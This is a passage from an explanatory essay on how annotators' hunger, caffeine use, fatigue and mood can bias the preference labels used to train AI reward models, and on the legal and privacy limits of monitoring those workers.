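where β is how much hunger changes the gap. If the gap is 1 after eating and −0.5 when hungry, β is −1.5. An ordinary reward model would blend the two, but this one estimates them separately. The developer can then set x to 0 and train the system on what people prefer after eating, or set it to the share of users who are hungry at a given time. Choosing between these takes a normative assumption. A realistic model would also need a separate β for each quality that hunger might affect, such as warmth or length.

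The method fails when nearly everyone is in the same state. With 1,000 labels, half of them from people who have had caffeine, and opinion evenly split, the random error in the estimated effect of caffeine is about 3 percentage points. It rises to 5 points if 90% of the labels come from people who have had caffeine, and to 11 if 98% do. If they all do, the data contain no information about what people would choose without caffeine, however many labels there are. The estimate could also reflect other differences between caffeine users and abstainers.

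In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to real annotators' work. Over six days, 94 people on a professional platform gave about a million answers to questions about street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being. The model estimated how likely an answer was to differ from the majority's, given the annotator, the image and how long the annotator had worked without a long pause.

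Disagreement fell and then rose as people kept working. Taken at face value, the coefficients put its lowest point at about an hour and a half and its return to the starting level at a little over three hours. That is consistent with people warming up and then tiring. But they chose their own hours, so those who worked longer may have differed in other ways, and a second dataset with 18 annotators showed no clear pattern once the model accounted for differences between people and images. Knowing how long someone had been working also improved the predictions much less than knowing who they were or which image they were judging.

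Liao and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority's. If most annotators were tired and made the same mistake, the few who got it right would have been marked wrong.

### Giving inconsistent judgments less weight

A developer can also repeat questions to measure how consistent each person is, then give less weight to answers from inconsistent people. This reduces noise because guesses count for less.

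It doesn't correct a shift that everyone shares. Let w be the weight the developer gives each person and p the probability that the person would choose the warm reply at baseline. If a shared state adds δ to everyone's probability, the weighted average is

Σw(p + δ) / Σw = Σwp / Σw + δ.

If everyone has the same bias δ, no choice of weights will remove it. If only some people are affected, giving more weight to consistent people could reduce the bias if those affected are less consistent than the others, or increase it if they are more consistent.

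Weighting people by consistency can also change whose opinions count, as happened when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters. They suggest looking at why an answer changed before deciding what to do about it. One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times, probably because they had no real opinion of it. Discounting such ratings loses little. The same person's two scores for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model were 33 points apart. That person may have been weighing fairness against evasiveness, and both scores could be useful.

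*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was stricter and kept only strong preferences, because people often changed their minds about slight ones. That left 291 of 821 judgments. This makes sense for testing whether a model can predict clear preferences, but in a training set it would discard many close comparisons, from which the developer has most to learn.

### Choosing annotators by mood and fatigue

Another idea is to give each question to whoever is in the best state to answer it. Mortágua's master's dissertation, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), tested this in a simulation of active learning, in which a model picks the examples whose labels would improve it most. A recommendation system then chose one of 30 simulated annotators based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue.

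Mortágua invented the annotators' moods and tiredness and assumed how much each affected accuracy. Each point of mood on a ten-point scale changed accuracy by 6%. Fatigue set in after 50 labels and rose by a level every 20 labels after that, and each level lowered accuracy by either 2% or 4%. Compared with choosing annotators by past accuracy alone, the system produced 37% more correct labels when the drop was 2% and 42% more when it was 4%. The models trained on those labels were only about 2.5% and 3.7% more accurate, respectively.

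These results don't show that the method would work with people. The system did better partly because it knew the rules that generated the errors. The baseline may also have been too easy to beat, since it chose annotators by past accuracy alone and could send question after question to the same few. An annotator who labelled 200 examples in a row would reach the eighth fatigue level and lose up to 32 percentage points of accuracy. Sharing the work evenly might have achieved much of the gain without anyone tracking moods. The tasks, such as identifying a handwritten digit, also had right answers, so the simulation didn't test judgments of taste.

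Mortágua calls for tests with real annotators. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned annotators to work hungry or fed, or tired or rested, and compared their preference labels.

### Breaks, meals and shifts

Employers can improve working conditions without knowing who is tired, hungry, or affected by caffeine or nicotine. They can schedule breaks, keep shifts short, make time for meals, and let people have their usual coffee or cigarette. No major AI company appears to have published such rules for people who compare chatbot answers, but some academic teams describe theirs.

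*BanglaMemeX* (2026), which describes a dataset of 3,000 internet memes, reports its annotators' work schedule in unusual detail. They worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes completely away from the task. They labelled at most about 40 to 50 memes a day, because in a trial period they had reported losing concentration beyond that. The researchers didn't compare this schedule with any other, so it is a sensible precaution but not evidence that breaks improve labels. *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (2024), which describes a personality dataset, says only that annotators had "adequate breaks".

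The right session length probably depends on the workforce. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) surveyed online workers about long-running studies and found that those on Prolific preferred sessions of under an hour, while those on Mechanical Turk and Toloka preferred about two hours. These are preferences about paid work, so they don't show how long people can work before they start making mistakes.

Breaks help only if people can take them without losing pay or falling behind on their targets. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of data annotation companies, found that annotators had no say in their daily targets and that companies commonly raised a target as soon as most people could meet it. An annotator who has to make up the lost time may work through lunch. A developer who wants rested annotators should therefore pay for breaks and lower the target to allow for them.

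Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators finish each batch within a set period and watching for long runs of the same label. In their project, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh as these runs grew longer. Speed was a poor warning sign because annotators spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

If annotators all judge a batch at the same time of day, such as just before lunch, they may agree because they are all hungry. Spreading each kind of question randomly across the day would be better. Hunger would then affect only some of the labels for each kind, and the developer could compare judgments made at different times without asking who had eaten.

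### What monitoring costs annotators

A record of someone's caffeine, nicotine, meals and sleep can reveal more than their fitness to judge a chatbot. A woman who suddenly gives up coffee may be pregnant, and someone who misses lunch every day for a month may be observing Ramadan. Poor sleep can be a sign of depression or of a new baby. Annotators who need the money may feel they have to answer questions about these habits, even if answering is officially voluntary.

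The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts this kind of monitoring. An employer needs a specific legal justification to process health data, which would probably include saliva tests and detailed sleep records. Consent is seldom enough, because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer.

The EU's AI Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban wouldn't cover a camera that detects drowsiness, but it would cover most systems that detect mood. So a developer couldn't simply automate the mood ratings in Mortágua's simulation by watching annotators' faces.

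People who find work through online platforms have further protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, to infer their health, or to collect data when they aren't working or offering to work. A platform that made its annotators wear sleep trackers at night would almost certainly break these rules.

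American law is patchier. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers with 15 or more employees require medical examinations of current staff only when these are job-related and consistent with business necessity. If a cotinine test counts as a medical examination, a developer would struggle to justify it, because there is little evidence that nicotine makes preference labels worse. Asking whether someone has had coffee is probably allowed. The Act's employment rules don't protect independent contractors, and many online annotators are contractors. More than half of the states protect workers who smoke off duty by law, though the details vary.

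A developer can learn a good deal without monitoring everyone. Employers already know what time it is and how long an annotator has been working, and both are related to tiredness and hunger. For anything more personal, they could pay a small group of volunteers to join a separate study. The researchers would keep the answers from anyone who assigns work, so annotators could admit to a sleepless night without risking the next day's pay.
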